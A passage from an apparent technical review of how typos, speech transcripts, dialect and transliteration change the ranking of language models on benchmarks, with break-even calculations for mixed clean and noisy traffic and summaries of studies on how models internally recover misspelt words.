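The scoring puts the decoders at a disadvantage. A decoder writes out the trigger and may add or omit a Bangla word ending, which counts as wrong even if the model finds the right event. An encoder labels words already in the sentence, so it has fewer chances to make this mistake. XLM-R Large's 10-point lead on clean news may be partly due to this scoring rule. If approximate triggers are good enough, Gemma might become the better choice at a share of transcripts below 79%.

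The decoders were also small by current standards. On transcripts, Gemma scored 48.8 with 1 billion parameters and 59.5 with 4 billion, so a much larger decoder might win by a larger margin, though it would cost more to run, particularly with 40 questions per sentence. The study also covers only one task in one language. In that task, one damaged word can hide the answer, whereas the support team's messages usually contain several clues to the right desk.

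Some of the printed figures are wrong. The paper lists a drop of 1.65 points for Llama 3.1 8B on transcripts, but the model's scores differ by 2.35. For the smaller BanglaBERT, the printed drops are 8.02 and 15.42, but the scores give 10.56 and 16.00. The text also describes BanglaBERT Large as the best model on clean news, although XLM-R Large scores higher in the results table. It is safer to calculate the drops from the scores than to rely on the printed ones.

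### Reversals in other studies

The largest reversal also comes from research on Bangla. *Robustness of LLMs to Transliteration Perturbations in Bangla* (Haider, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) converted 20% of the words in its test texts to Latin letters, because many people type some Bangla words that way. These spellings are not errors, but like errors they are unfamiliar to a model. In fake-news detection, BanglaBERT's accuracy fell from 93.0% to 48.6%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 85.9% to 84.9%. BanglaBERT's macro-F1 on the converted texts was 32.7, which is what a model with that accuracy would get by giving every article the same label.

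The result was different for hate speech. With 20% of words converted, BanglaBERT's macro-F1 fell from 91.5 to 87.2, still higher than any other model's. With whole sentences converted, BanglaBERT's score fell to 60.0, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score, 82.0.

Noise in a recording can also reverse which system does better. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, compared Gemini 2.0 Flash, which processes audio directly, with a pipeline in which the speech recogniser Whisper writes a transcript and a Qwen model reads it. Both had to decide whether a spoken sentence was positive or negative. Gemini was 2.0 points ahead in quiet conditions and 5.6 points behind when background chatter was as loud as the speaker. The noise tests used two synthetic voices. With all six voices in the study, Gemini's lead in quiet conditions was 1.2 points.

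Dialect isn't an error either, but it too can change the ranking. In *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech*, Blaschke, Winkler and Plank (2025) trained models on requests in standard German and tested them on Bavarian versions. XLM-R Large was the best text model in standard German, but the older mBERT beat it by 6 points in Bavarian. A model that used Whisper's encoder to classify the recorded requests without a transcript did better still, scoring 82.7% in standard German and 72.5% in Bavarian. The text models showed no reversal on a second set of requests, where mBERT led in both varieties.

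The table applies the mixed-traffic formula to one pair of models from each study. Scores are accuracy, except in the first row, where they are macro-F1. The last column gives the share of noisy inputs above which the second model is better.

| Study | Stronger on clean input → noisy score | Rival → noisy score | Noisy condition | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sijan and colleagues | XLM-R Large, 70.6 → 56.9 | Gemma 3 4B, 60.6 → 59.5 | Speech transcripts | 79% |
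| Brom and Weigang | Laya, 97.3 → 91.6 | Jev, 96.1 → 94.3 | Mixed noise, typos in 20% of words | 31% |
| Blaschke and colleagues | XLM-R Large, 85.9 → 59.0 | mBERT, 83.5 → 65.0 | Bavarian text | 29% |
| Billa | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 90.4 → 80.2 | Whisper and Qwen, 88.4 → 85.8 | Loud chatter | 26% |
| Haider and colleagues | BanglaBERT, 93.0 → 48.6 | GPT-4o, 85.9 → 84.9 | 20% of words in Latin letters | 16% |

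GPT-4o needs the smallest share of noisy inputs to come out ahead, even though it is 7 points behind on clean text, because BanglaBERT fails almost completely on mixed scripts. Jev is only 1.2 points behind on clean text but needs twice the share, since its advantage on noisy text is also small. The researchers created all the noisy conditions except the transcripts and the dialect, and some are severe. With milder noise, a robust model would need a larger share of noisy inputs to come out ahead, or might not do so at all.

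### What the winning models had in common

In most of these cases, the winning model had probably been trained on more varied input. mBERT was the only text model in its comparison whose original training data included Bavarian. Billa attributes the pipeline's robustness to Whisper's training on 680,000 hours of varied audio, and Haider and colleagues suggest that differences in exposure to mixed scripts explain some of their results. The Bangla event study also fits this pattern, because XLM-R Large regained the lead after training on transcripts.

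A model trained on clean data can also learn to rely on features that noise removes. Brom and Weigang trained Laya to recognise fake news in Portuguese, and it classified 98.1% of clean articles correctly, against 71.6% for Jev. Typos barely lowered its accuracy, but removing the punctuation lowered it by 34 points, because fake and real articles in the training data were punctuated differently and Laya had learned to use the difference. When the articles had typos and no accents, capitals or punctuation, its accuracy fell by 34 to 40 points, which would put it behind Jev unless Jev lost more than about 7 points.

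A model designed to cope with noise may still do worse than a stronger model on noisy text. In *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*, Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026) converted Llama 3.2 3B into a version that reads text as bytes, the small units in which computers store characters. A typo changes only a few bytes, so it should disrupt this version less than one that reads tokens. On a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a passage, the original scored 73.8% on clean text and an average of 54.1% over five kinds of noise. The byte version scored slightly lower on both, at 72.9% and 53.3%. It did better only on text with missing characters, by 0.3 points, and on text with spaces between the letters, by 2.2 points.

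Bao and colleagues then trained both versions on noisy examples from the same test's training data. After this training, the byte version scored higher than the original on both clean text (73.6% against 71.9%) and noisy text (59.0% against 57.2%). The ranking changed because of the training rather than the noise level.

The stronger model is often better on noisy text too, as with the Gemma and Qwen models that Zhao and colleagues tested. In Billa's tests, the open-weight models that process audio directly were no better than the pipeline at classifying the content of quiet recordings, and their performance generally fell more when there was chatter. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, found that newer translation models coped much better with many kinds of noise than older ones, even when their clean scores were similar.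 The developers of the openly available models had used no special techniques to make them robust. When two candidates are level on clean text, a team can choose the more robust one without giving up any accuracy.

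## How far can rankings on clean benchmarks be trusted?

A ranking on clean text is a fairly good guide to performance on noisy text when one model leads by a wide margin, but a poor one when the candidates are within a few points of each other. The more the candidates differ in how many points they lose to noise, the wider the margin has to be. In one recent test, typos erased a lead of more than 9 points.

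### Forty-one models with and without typos

That test comes from Ganesh and colleagues, who compared 41 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) with up to 9 billion parameters. Each model received a user's request and a list of intents, with no solved examples, and had to reply with the right intent. For the noise tests, the researchers used 500 requests from MASSIVE, a collection of voice-assistant requests with 60 intents. They altered the requests in four ways: adding random typos, swapping neighbouring words, removing punctuation and lowercasing all text.

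Typos did by far the most damage. Among the 28 models that got more than 30% of the clean requests right, the drops ranged from 1.3 to about 26 points. Swapped words lowered scores by 2.2 points on average, and removing punctuation made almost no difference.

Lowercasing didn't change any model's score because MASSIVE is already in lower case, as Brom and Weigang mention in their own tests on it. The result therefore can't show how the models handle customers who leave out capitals. The punctuation test may have a similar weakness, since short spoken requests contain little punctuation to remove.

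### Is the model with the smallest drop the best choice?

Ganesh and colleagues state the exact typo drops of four models. Subtracting them from the clean scores gives the noisy scores. ("Instruct" in a name means that the developer trained the model further to follow instructions. A base model hasn't had that training.)

| Model | Clean score | Drop with typos | Noisy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 71.8% | 11.7 points | 60.1% |
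| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.2% | 6.9 points | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.4% | 1.3 points | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.8% | 25.9 points | 25.9% |

Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest clean score of all 41 models, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct came tenth. Ganesh and colleagues recommend Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for input with many typos because its score dropped the least.

The noisy scores don't establish that the model is the best choice. It scores only 1 point higher than Qwen2-7B-Instruct, or about five requests in 500, and each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the two are effectively tied.

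Another model may also have done better than both. Four models that aren't in the table scored between 68.6% and 69.4% on clean requests, and any of them would beat Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct if it lost less than about 7.5 points to noise. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, would fall from 68.8% to 61.9% if it lost the same 6.9 points as its Instruct version.

Even if the 1-point lead is real, it matters only when nearly all messages contain typos. Qwen2-7B-Instruct leads by 9.4 points on clean requests, so the formula for mixed traffic gives

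p* = 9.4 / (9.4 + 1.0) = 0.90

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is better than Qwen2-7B-Instruct only if more than about 90% of messages are as noisy as those in the test. For a support team whose messages are mostly clean, Qwen2-7B-Instruct is the better choice, even though its performance drops much more on noisy input.

Still, the clean ranking was a very poor guide to performance on noisy requests. The 9.4-point lead on clean requests was about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it disappeared when the requests contained typos. Another set of typos could easily put either model a few points ahead, but it probably wouldn't restore a lead of that size.

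Ganesh and colleagues used only one random set of typos, and they note that their robustness result might not hold for others. The choice of random errors doesn't always matter much, though. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of errors in the letters that make up Korean syllables, repeated its tests with two more sets of random errors. Mean accuracy changed by at most 0.07 points, and the widest spread for any one model and type of error was 0.57 points. The differences could be larger in a test with only 500 short requests.

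Two details make the English test harder to apply. The description of the typos gives no noise level, so a team can't tell whether its own messages are more or less noisy than the test's. The drops also look slightly off. One request in 500 is worth 0.2 points, so every drop should be an even number of tenths, but all four in the table are odd numbers of tenths. The researchers may have calculated them from a slightly different set of requests.

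### Clean rankings that disagree with each other

Another reason to doubt a clean ranking is that it can change with the test set. Ganesh and colleagues also compared the models on seven other sets of clean requests, and the order varied. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 had the best overall average, but on MASSIVE it scored 62.2%, nearly 10 points behind the leader. No two of the top five models on MASSIVE differed by a statistically significant amount.

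Easy benchmarks can hide large differences. On SNIPS, which has only seven intents, 32 of the 41 models scored above 80%. One of them, an older base model called BLOOM-7B, scored 91.4% on SNIPS but only 25.0% on MASSIVE. A team comparing candidates on SNIPS might think them equally good and pick the cheapest, although one of them would fail on a longer list of intents even without typos.

### Brittlebench

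Most of those 41 models are small. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested larger ones as well, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers, most of them at Meta, took six multiple-choice benchmarks, from general knowledge (MMLU) to graduate-level science (GPQA), and altered the questions in 15 ways that were meant to leave the right answer unchanged. The alterations fall into four groups:

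- **Word-level changes:** typos, deleted function words such as "the" and "of", extra spaces, and words split in two or run together.
- **Padding:** five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the question.
- **Additions:** a role for the model to play, an emotional appeal, or an explanatory rewording.
- **Paraphrases:** the same question with other words or another sentence structure.

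Only the word-level changes resemble input noise. The researchers used GPT-5 to check whether these changes left the questions answerable, and it flagged five of 2,400 altered questions as having lost something essential. People checked a smaller sample, and their judgments matched GPT-5's in 94% of cases.

The typos were far denser than in most real text. The default setting gives each word a 50% chance of a typo.

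The table shows accuracy averaged over the six benchmarks, with no solved examples in the prompt. The last column gives the largest drop from any of the word-level changes.

| Model | Clean | Typos | Function words deleted | Extra spaces | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 74.0 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 74.4 | 74.1 | 72.2 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 70.0 | 72.6 | 77.3 | 8.5 |
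| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 66.4 | 68.9 | 73.2 | 9.3 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 64.7 | 65.6 | 69.5 | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 58.9 | 59.4 | 60.9 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 57.6 | 58.3 | 59.1 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 34.2 | 37.3 | 34.1 | 9.4 |

GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B lost almost the same number of points, but GPT-5 still answered nearly twice as many noisy questions correctly. The drops vary widely between benchmarks. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 4.1 to 17.2 points for GPT-5 and 4.2 to 10.1 for Claude, so the study doesn't show that Claude is more robust than GPT-5. Claude's largest drop came from extra spaces, and it lost 4.3 points with typos alone.

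### What the brittleness score measures

Romanou and colleagues also separate two reasons for wrong answers. Some questions are too hard for a model in any version, while others it gets right in one version and wrong in another. If Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the variance of Y over all questions and versions has two parts:

Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question

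The brittleness score is the variance within questions divided by the total variance. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right in every version, gets 20 wrong in every version, and gets the other 20 right in half of their versions. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Only the last 20 questions vary from version to version, so the variance within questions is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The brittleness score is 0.05 / 0.21, or about 24%.

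The score was around 50% for most of the open-weight models and above 25% for the two commercial models. These are upper limits because each model answered each version only once, so any change in a model's answers to identical text also counts as brittleness.

A high score doesn't mean that noise lowers accuracy. The model in the example could get a different 10 of its 20 unstable questions right in each version and still score 70% every time. It would be unreliable for any one customer, but its ranking wouldn't fall. The score on noisy input is more useful for choosing a model.

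### When does a ranking count as changed?

*Brittlebench* found that a single alteration changed the relative ranking of the models in 63% of cases. This figure covers only the six open-weight models, which were ranked on each benchmark separately, before and after each alteration. Any difference in the order counts as a change, even a swap between two neighbouring models that were almost level. The paper doesn't report how large the gaps between the swapped models were.

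It does report how similar the rankings were before and after, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when the order is identical. With six models, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation to 0.94, and moving one model past two others lowers it to 0.83. For typos, the average correlation was 0.82 without solved examples in the prompt and 0.95 with them. So on a typical benchmark, typos moved models by a place or two without solved examples, and hardly at all with them.

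The largest changes came from padding, with correlations of 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks when the prompt had no examples. Qwen3 4B was 2.8 points behind Qwen3 8B on clean questions but 6.5 points ahead when the questions were in quotation marks. A team's own software usually controls this kind of formatting, so the team can avoid the problem by fixing the prompt. The 63% figure is therefore weaker evidence about typing errors than it seems.

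Rankings by the averages in the table are more stable than rankings on single benchmarks. None of the word-level changes altered the order of the six open-weight models. Claude, which is not open-weight, is 2.9 points behind Qwen3 32B on clean questions, 0.4 points ahead with typos and 7.9 points behind with extra spaces. The 0.4-point lead is too small to mean much.

The one large change in ranking involved Qwen3 32B when the prompt included a few solved examples. It had the highest average score of the six models on clean input, 77.9%, but only 1.2 points more than Qwen3 8B. Typos lowered its score to 59.6% and put it fourth. Rankings on the separate benchmarks hardly changed, so the fall probably comes mostly from a very large drop on one of them. A team would want to know which one, because the average doesn't show whether its own task is affected.

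### How close were the models that changed places?

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 models on MMLU, SQuAD and AMEGA (a set of open-ended medical questions). They had a language model replace words with synonyms or rearrange the sentences. Both show whether a ranking stays the same when the text changes, although neither is input noise.

Replacing words with synonyms lowered MMLU accuracy by 7.7 points on average, and rearranging sentences lowered it by 1.6. Some of the loss from synonyms may be due to flawed rewrites. In the paper's example, Abraham Maslow's "hierarchy of needs" becomes a "ladder of necessities", which would also confuse a student.

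To compare rankings, Kostić and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which depends on how many pairs of models change places:

tau = 1 − 2 × (pairs that change places) / (all pairs)

The 23 models form 253 pairs. When words were replaced with synonyms, Kendall's tau with the clean ranking was 0.98 on MMLU, 0.93 on SQuAD and 0.89 on AMEGA. Ignoring ties, roughly 2, 9 and 14 pairs changed order, so even on AMEGA about 94% of pairs kept their order.

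The pairs that did change places were close to begin with. The published MMLU scores show two clear swaps, in which GPT-4.1 mini overtook GPT-OSS-20b after trailing by 0.7 points and Gemma 3 4B overtook Llama 3.2 3B after trailing by 0.8. Even a fall of several places can mean very little when many models have nearly the same score. On SQuAD, Kostić and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 Nano fell from eighth place to twelfth, but the four models that passed it had been at most 0.4 points behind on the study's measure of similarity to the correct answer.

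### When a clean lead survives

When the *Brittlebench* prompts had no solved examples, typos lowered scores by 4.3 to 9.3 points, so they couldn't overturn a lead of more than about 5 points. With solved examples, Qwen3 32B lost 18.3 points to typos and fell behind Llama 3.3 70B, which it had led by about 10. In the test by Ganesh and colleagues, the drops differed by up to 25 points, and a 9-point lead wasn't safe either. A rule such as "trust any lead above 5 points" therefore won't work for every set of candidates.

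Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested four open-weight models at several noise levels. They used 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks covering reading, common sense and school mathematics, and ran each test with three random seeds. One kind of noise replaced a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. The table averages their results over the four benchmarks.

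| Model | Clean | 5% of words | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9 | 79.5 | 73.2 | 57.4 | 39.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.4 | 71.5 | 68.0 | 57.1 | 45.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 61.0 | 55.0 | 43.4 | 35.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 58.8 | 52.9 | 47.6 | 38.6 | 33.4 |

Up to 10% noise, the order stays the same and all the leads remain above 5 points. Gemma then catches up with Qwen at about 20% and is ahead by 5 points at 30%. The ranking of two current kinds of model therefore does reverse, but only at noise levels where neither would be much use. At 20% both have lost more than 20 points, and at 30% they are not far above the 31% or so that guessing would get on these benchmarks.

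These losses are unusually steep. With 30% of words mistyped, all four models scored close to chance on questions with two possible answers, although a person could still read most of the text. The Gemma model that Zhao and colleagues tested lost far less on reading comprehension, even though its input had more typos. The errors in this experiment may also have damaged instructions or answer options, so the noise level at which Gemma catches up with Qwen may not apply to other prompts.

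A very large lead on clean input can even grow under noise. Brom and Weigang also tested Laya as released, without further training on MASSIVE. It scored 81.6% on clean English requests, 14.5 points behind Jev, and was 21.7 points behind under the heaviest mixed noise. A team could have rejected this version of Laya based on the clean scores alone.

### Can size or clean score predict the drop?

Larger or more accurate models don't always lose fewer points when the input is noisy. Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are the same size and come from the same developer, yet one lost nine times as many points as the other. *LANTERN* (2026), another comparison of small open-weight models, found that the effect of typos depended on both the model and the dataset, with no clear link to size. Gemma 2 2B scored higher with typos than without them on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

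Kostić and colleagues found that when words were replaced with synonyms, larger models lost more points than smaller ones on MMLU but fewer on SQuAD and AMEGA. The MMLU result may be partly because the smallest models had few points to lose. Llama 3.2 1B scored 25.7% on the clean questions, about what guessing gives with four options, and lost only 0.9 points.

### The test setup can change the ranking too

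A benchmark score also depends on how the tester presents the questions and reads the answers. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) gave 12 open-weight models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 setups, all without input noise. The setups differed in the order of the options, the layout of the prompt, and whether the software read the model's written answer or picked the option the model gave the highest probability. Gemma 4 31B scored 31% in one setup and 89% in another. Mixtral 8x7B came eleventh in the standard setup and first in another.

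Four models came first in at least one of the 26 setups. Two of them won 24 setups, usually by about 3 to 5 points, and the other two won one each, by one question and three questions. As with rewording, some of the changes in first place were between nearly tied models. The method of reading the answers had the largest effect on whether a model kept its correct answers.

Similar problems affect the noise studies. Ganesh and colleagues allowed only 20 tokens per answer, and one small reasoning model scored 0% on MASSIVE because it used them all before giving a label. In *Brittlebench*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78.6% on the clean benchmarks, less than Qwen3 32B, but in a separate analysis it got 92.0% of clean questions right without step-by-step reasoning. That analysis left out questions where the software couldn't extract an answer, and it pooled the questions from all benchmarks instead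 of averaging the benchmark scores. Formatting may therefore explain part of Claude's lower score in the main table.

A published clean score and a noisy score from somebody else's test may differ for reasons unrelated to noise, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give a usable estimate of how much noise lowers performance. Both scores have to come from the same setup, preferably the one the team will use.

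### Do the strongest models make the choice unnecessary?

Strong commercial models still lose accuracy to typos, at least on difficult questions. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, with reasoning off and with reasoning set to high, and the older GPT-4o. Each model answered 100 questions from each of the four benchmarks, with errors in 10% of the words.

| Model | Clean | Neighbouring-key typos | Swapped letters |
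|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |

GPT-5.4 with high reasoning scored 2.7 points higher than GPT-4o on clean input but 4 points lower with neighbouring-key typos. With swapped letters, the two were level. The 4-point gap is only 16 questions out of 400, so it could be chance. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 stayed ahead of GPT-4o on both kinds of noise.

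Small tests can give quite different score drops for the same model. Neighbouring-key typos lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score by 1 point on one set of 100 mathematics problems and by 5 points on another set from the same benchmark.

It isn't clear whether reasoning makes models more or less robust. GPT-5.4 lost 14.7 points to neighbouring-key typos with high reasoning and 9.3 without it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a long chain of reasoning carries an early misreading forward. But Romanou and colleagues found a small opposite effect for Claude Opus 4.5, which lost 2.4 points with step-by-step reasoning and 2.8 without it.

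Reasoning can also be worth using when it increases the drop in accuracy caused by noise. When Zhu and colleagues swapped letters in mathematics problems, GPT-4o's score fell from 42% to 40% when it answered directly and from 90% to 70% when it reasoned step by step. Choosing the setting with the smaller drop would therefore mean scoring 30 points lower on the noisy problems.

The clean ranking will often be enough to choose between a strong commercial model and a small open-weight one. Zhu and colleagues found that both versions of GPT-5.4 beat all four small models on both clean and noisy questions. The ranking is less helpful for choosing among the strong models, because their clean scores are close together while the drops caused by noise can differ by several points. Developers have released newer models since these tests, and we can't tell from the GPT-5.4 results how those compare.

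Noise can also remain a problem outside English. In the Korean study, letter errors lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and of Qwen3-235B, which is far larger than the other open-weight models in that comparison. Letter errors hurt both models more than missing spaces did.

On simpler tasks, models may differ little in how much noise hurts them. Jev's average losses on voice-assistant requests ranged from 0.7 to 2.2 points for typos and mixed noise. If the support team's best candidate loses that little at the team's own noise level, a more robust rival can gain at most about 2 points on it, so a larger lead on clean text is safe.

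## Which tasks and kinds of noise do the most damage, and why?

Noise does the most damage when the answer depends on one particular word or number and the rest of the text doesn't reveal what it was. Calculation is therefore riskier than sorting messages by topic, and missing words are riskier than misspelt ones. Even a noise-robust model can't recover information that is no longer in the text.

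### What a typo does to the tokens

Because most misspellings are rare, the tokeniser (the program that divides text into tokens) breaks them into fragments, often in odd places. *TokSuite* gives the example of "doctor" mistyped as "doctro":

| Tokeniser | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | doctor | doct + ro |
| Llama 3.2 | doctor | do + ct + ro |
| mBERT | doctor | doc + tro |
| ByT5, which reads bytes | d + o + c + t + o + r | d + o + c + t + r + o |

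During training, a model learns a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. The embedding of "doctor" reflects the many sentences in which that word appeared. The fragments "doct" and "ro" have embeddings too, but the model learned them from other words that contained those fragments. According to *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), embeddings also don't directly encode the letters of a token, and the model recovers them only gradually in its later layers (the stages of calculation each token passes through). The model therefore has to work out the intended word from the fragments and the surrounding text.

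Typos can split a word into fragments that rarely appeared in the model's training data. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "asssembly", which splits into "ass" and the very rare "sembly". On question answering with typos designed to produce such fragments, Qwen3 8B lost 1.78% and Qwen3 32B lost 0.98%. Removing the rare fragments from the vocabulary cut these losses to 0.82% and 0.29%. Rare fragments therefore do some harm, but not enough to explain the large drops in other studies.

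A typo can also do harm without splitting a word into more tokens. When *TokSuite* changed "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is", 6 of its 14 models got the answer wrong, although both words are single tokens. The model receives a familiar token with the wrong meaning, and only the context shows that it's a mistake.

### Where in the network does a model recover the word?

Much of the repair takes place in the early and middle layers. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, on words that the tokeniser normally keeps whole. They either split each word into arbitrary pieces ("cats" into "ca" and "ts") or gave it a typo. After each layer, they checked which word in the vocabulary was closest to the model's internal state at the last piece. Around layer 15, where matches were most frequent, the closest word was the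 original for more than 80% of the words that were only split, but for only about 40% of those with typos. The original was the closest word in at least one layer for 93% of the split words and 66% of those with typos.

So wrong letters seem to be a bigger obstacle than unfamiliar pieces. But a model may interpret a word well enough without an exact match, so the 40% isn't a success rate on any task.

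In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use the recovered words. They gave three models correctly spelled multiple-choice questions split into single letters. On easy science questions, Qwen2.5 7B lost 2.3 points and Gemma 2 9B lost 3.5, but Llama 3.2 3B lost 35.8. The researchers then removed the part of the internal state corresponding to each recovered word. Scores fell sharply when the removal started in the early layers but hardly changed when it started in the late ones, so the models need the recovered words early on. Llama recovered only about a quarter of the words in its early layers, which may be why it did so badly.

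*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) finds that the repair has two steps. First, attention, which moves information between tokens, carries a signal from a word's earlier pieces to its last one. Then the feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, combines that signal with the last piece. In the twelve models studied, this happened mainly in the first 6 to 30% of the layers. Words split into more pieces needed more layers. In Llama 2 7B, most of the repair was complete by layer 2 for two-piece words and by layer 6 for six-piece words.

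Where a word is split can determine whether the model recovers it. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted words such as "technology" next, as it does after the whole word. When they split it into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" or "iet", apparently to complete "draft" or "diet". One typo in a word may therefore be harmless while another is not. Their experiments used correctly spelt words, so they explain how models handle the split but not the wrong letters.

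### How much does the context help?

Two studies from 2025 disagree about this. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) asked models to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". They kept only the definitions each model got right, then inserted a stray letter or digit into the most important word, as in "youneg" for "young". Accuracy fell from 100% to 86% for Gemma 2 2B, 93% for 9B and 95% for 27B.

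The researchers then looked for neurons that responded more strongly to typos than to clean text or to correctly spelt text cut into the same number of pieces. All the models had many of these neurons in the middle layers, which earlier research links to the use of wider context. When the researchers switched off the most responsive 0.5% of neurons in Gemma 2 2B, its accuracy fell from 86% to 73% on definitions with typos and from 100% to 84% on clean definitions. The neurons that help with typos also help with ordinary reading, so the model doesn't seem to have a separate spelling corrector.

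Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, found that context made little difference to how Llama models processed scrambled words. They scrambled the inner letters of long words, turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp", and blanked out some or all of the surrounding words. With a quarter of the inner letters scrambled, the models' internal state ended up almost the same as for the correct word, with or without context. With all of them scrambled, the similarity reached only about 0.5, where 1 means identical.

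The disagreement may come from the choice of words. Wang and colleagues scrambled only words of at least ten letters, and a long word can usually be identified from its letters alone, while a short one may not be, as when a customer types "form" for "from". Llama models also process text from left to right, so the internal state at a damaged word can't reflect later words. The model can still use those words when it produces its answer, but this experiment didn't measure that.

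### Why do some tasks suffer more than others?

Misspellings do more damage when a task requires every misspelt word than when any one of them is enough. Suppose a text contains five misspelt words, and a model recovers each with 90% probability, independently of the others. The model recovers all five in 0.9⁵, or 59%, of cases, and at least one in 99.999%.

Noise in one word is unlikely to matter in a complaint that mentions a parcel, a courier, a depot, a tracking number and a late delivery, since any of these points to the delivery desk. A mathematics problem about the change from three purchases is more sensitive to single words. So is finding events in Bangla news, where the larger decoder models had a consistent advantage only when the trigger, the word that signals the event, was misspelt.

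Zhao and colleagues made the broadest comparison of tasks, using their typo program, MulTypo. The program chooses words with a probability proportional to the square root of their length, so a nine-letter word is 1.5 times as likely to get a typo as a four-letter word. After each typo it halves that word's chance of being chosen again, which spreads the errors out. Within a chosen word, it picks a position, usually towards the middle or end, and makes one of the four keyboard slips, following the layout for that language. It doesn't change numbers, whether written in digits or words.

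At least 15 people per language judged whether the sentences looked natural. On average, English readers found 10.0 of 15 MulTypo sentences natural, against 4.8 from the simpler program that ignores keyboard layout. MulTypo also did significantly better in ten of the other eleven languages. The exception was Arabic, where it scored 6.0 and the simpler program 6.6. Two-thirds of the sentences had typos in 40 or 70% of their words, so readers may have rejected some because they had too many typos, not because the typos were unrealistic.

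Zhao and colleagues found that typos do more damage in tasks where the model has to write or reason. They conclude that natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, is relatively robust. They tested 18 models on tasks covering 12 languages, using three sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2, with and without instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions). They put typos in 10, 40 or 70% of the words in the test material but none in the instructions. With 10% typos, the Qwen models' average on natural language inference hardly changed. In mathematics, their average fell from about 40 on clean text to about 27 with 70% typos.

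### Is inference really more robust?

The difference between tasks looks smaller once scores are adjusted for guessing. The table gives scores for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B, averaged over English, German, French and Hindi. The last column shows what share of its above-chance score the model lost between the lowest and highest typo rates.

| Task | Guessing | 10% typos | 40% | 70% | Lost above guessing |
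|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 33 | 55.8 | 49.3 | 43.2 | 56% |
| General knowledge | 25 | 43.4 | 37.5 | 31.3 | 66% |
| Reading comprehension | 25 | 76.6 | 64.9 | 61.9 | 29% |
| Mathematics | about 0 | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 | 28% |
| Translation | – | 35.4 | 31.4 | 29.7 | 16% |

Inference has three possible answers, so a model that guesses still gets about a third right. Gemma lost 12.6 points on inference and 15.0 on mathematics, but its inference score without noise was only 22.5 points above guessing. Part of the apparent robustness of inference therefore comes from the points a model can get by guessing. Of these tasks, translation lost the smallest share of its score, but translation scores aren't percentages of correct answers, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

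The type of typo made the biggest difference in mathematics. At 70%, Gemma scored 38.8 with MulTypo's errors, but 12.0 with the simpler program's errors and 16.4 with errors taken from Wikipedia corrections. One possible reason is that MulTypo doesn't alter numbers. A model can often recover "aplpes" from the context, but changing "15 apples" to "16 apples" changes the answer to the problem. Zhao and colleagues left numbers unchanged for this reason, but don't say whether the other two methods did the same. A service that handles prices, doses or order numbers could lose more accuracy than the MulTypo scores suggest.

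Typos still reduce accuracy in mathematics when the problems are harder. Zhao and colleagues also gave three Qwen3 models problems from AIME, an American competition for strong school students, in five languages. Accuracy generally fell as typos increased, but it fell less for the larger models. With only 60 problems per language, small differences between models or languages could be due to chance.

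### Size, tuning, examples and language

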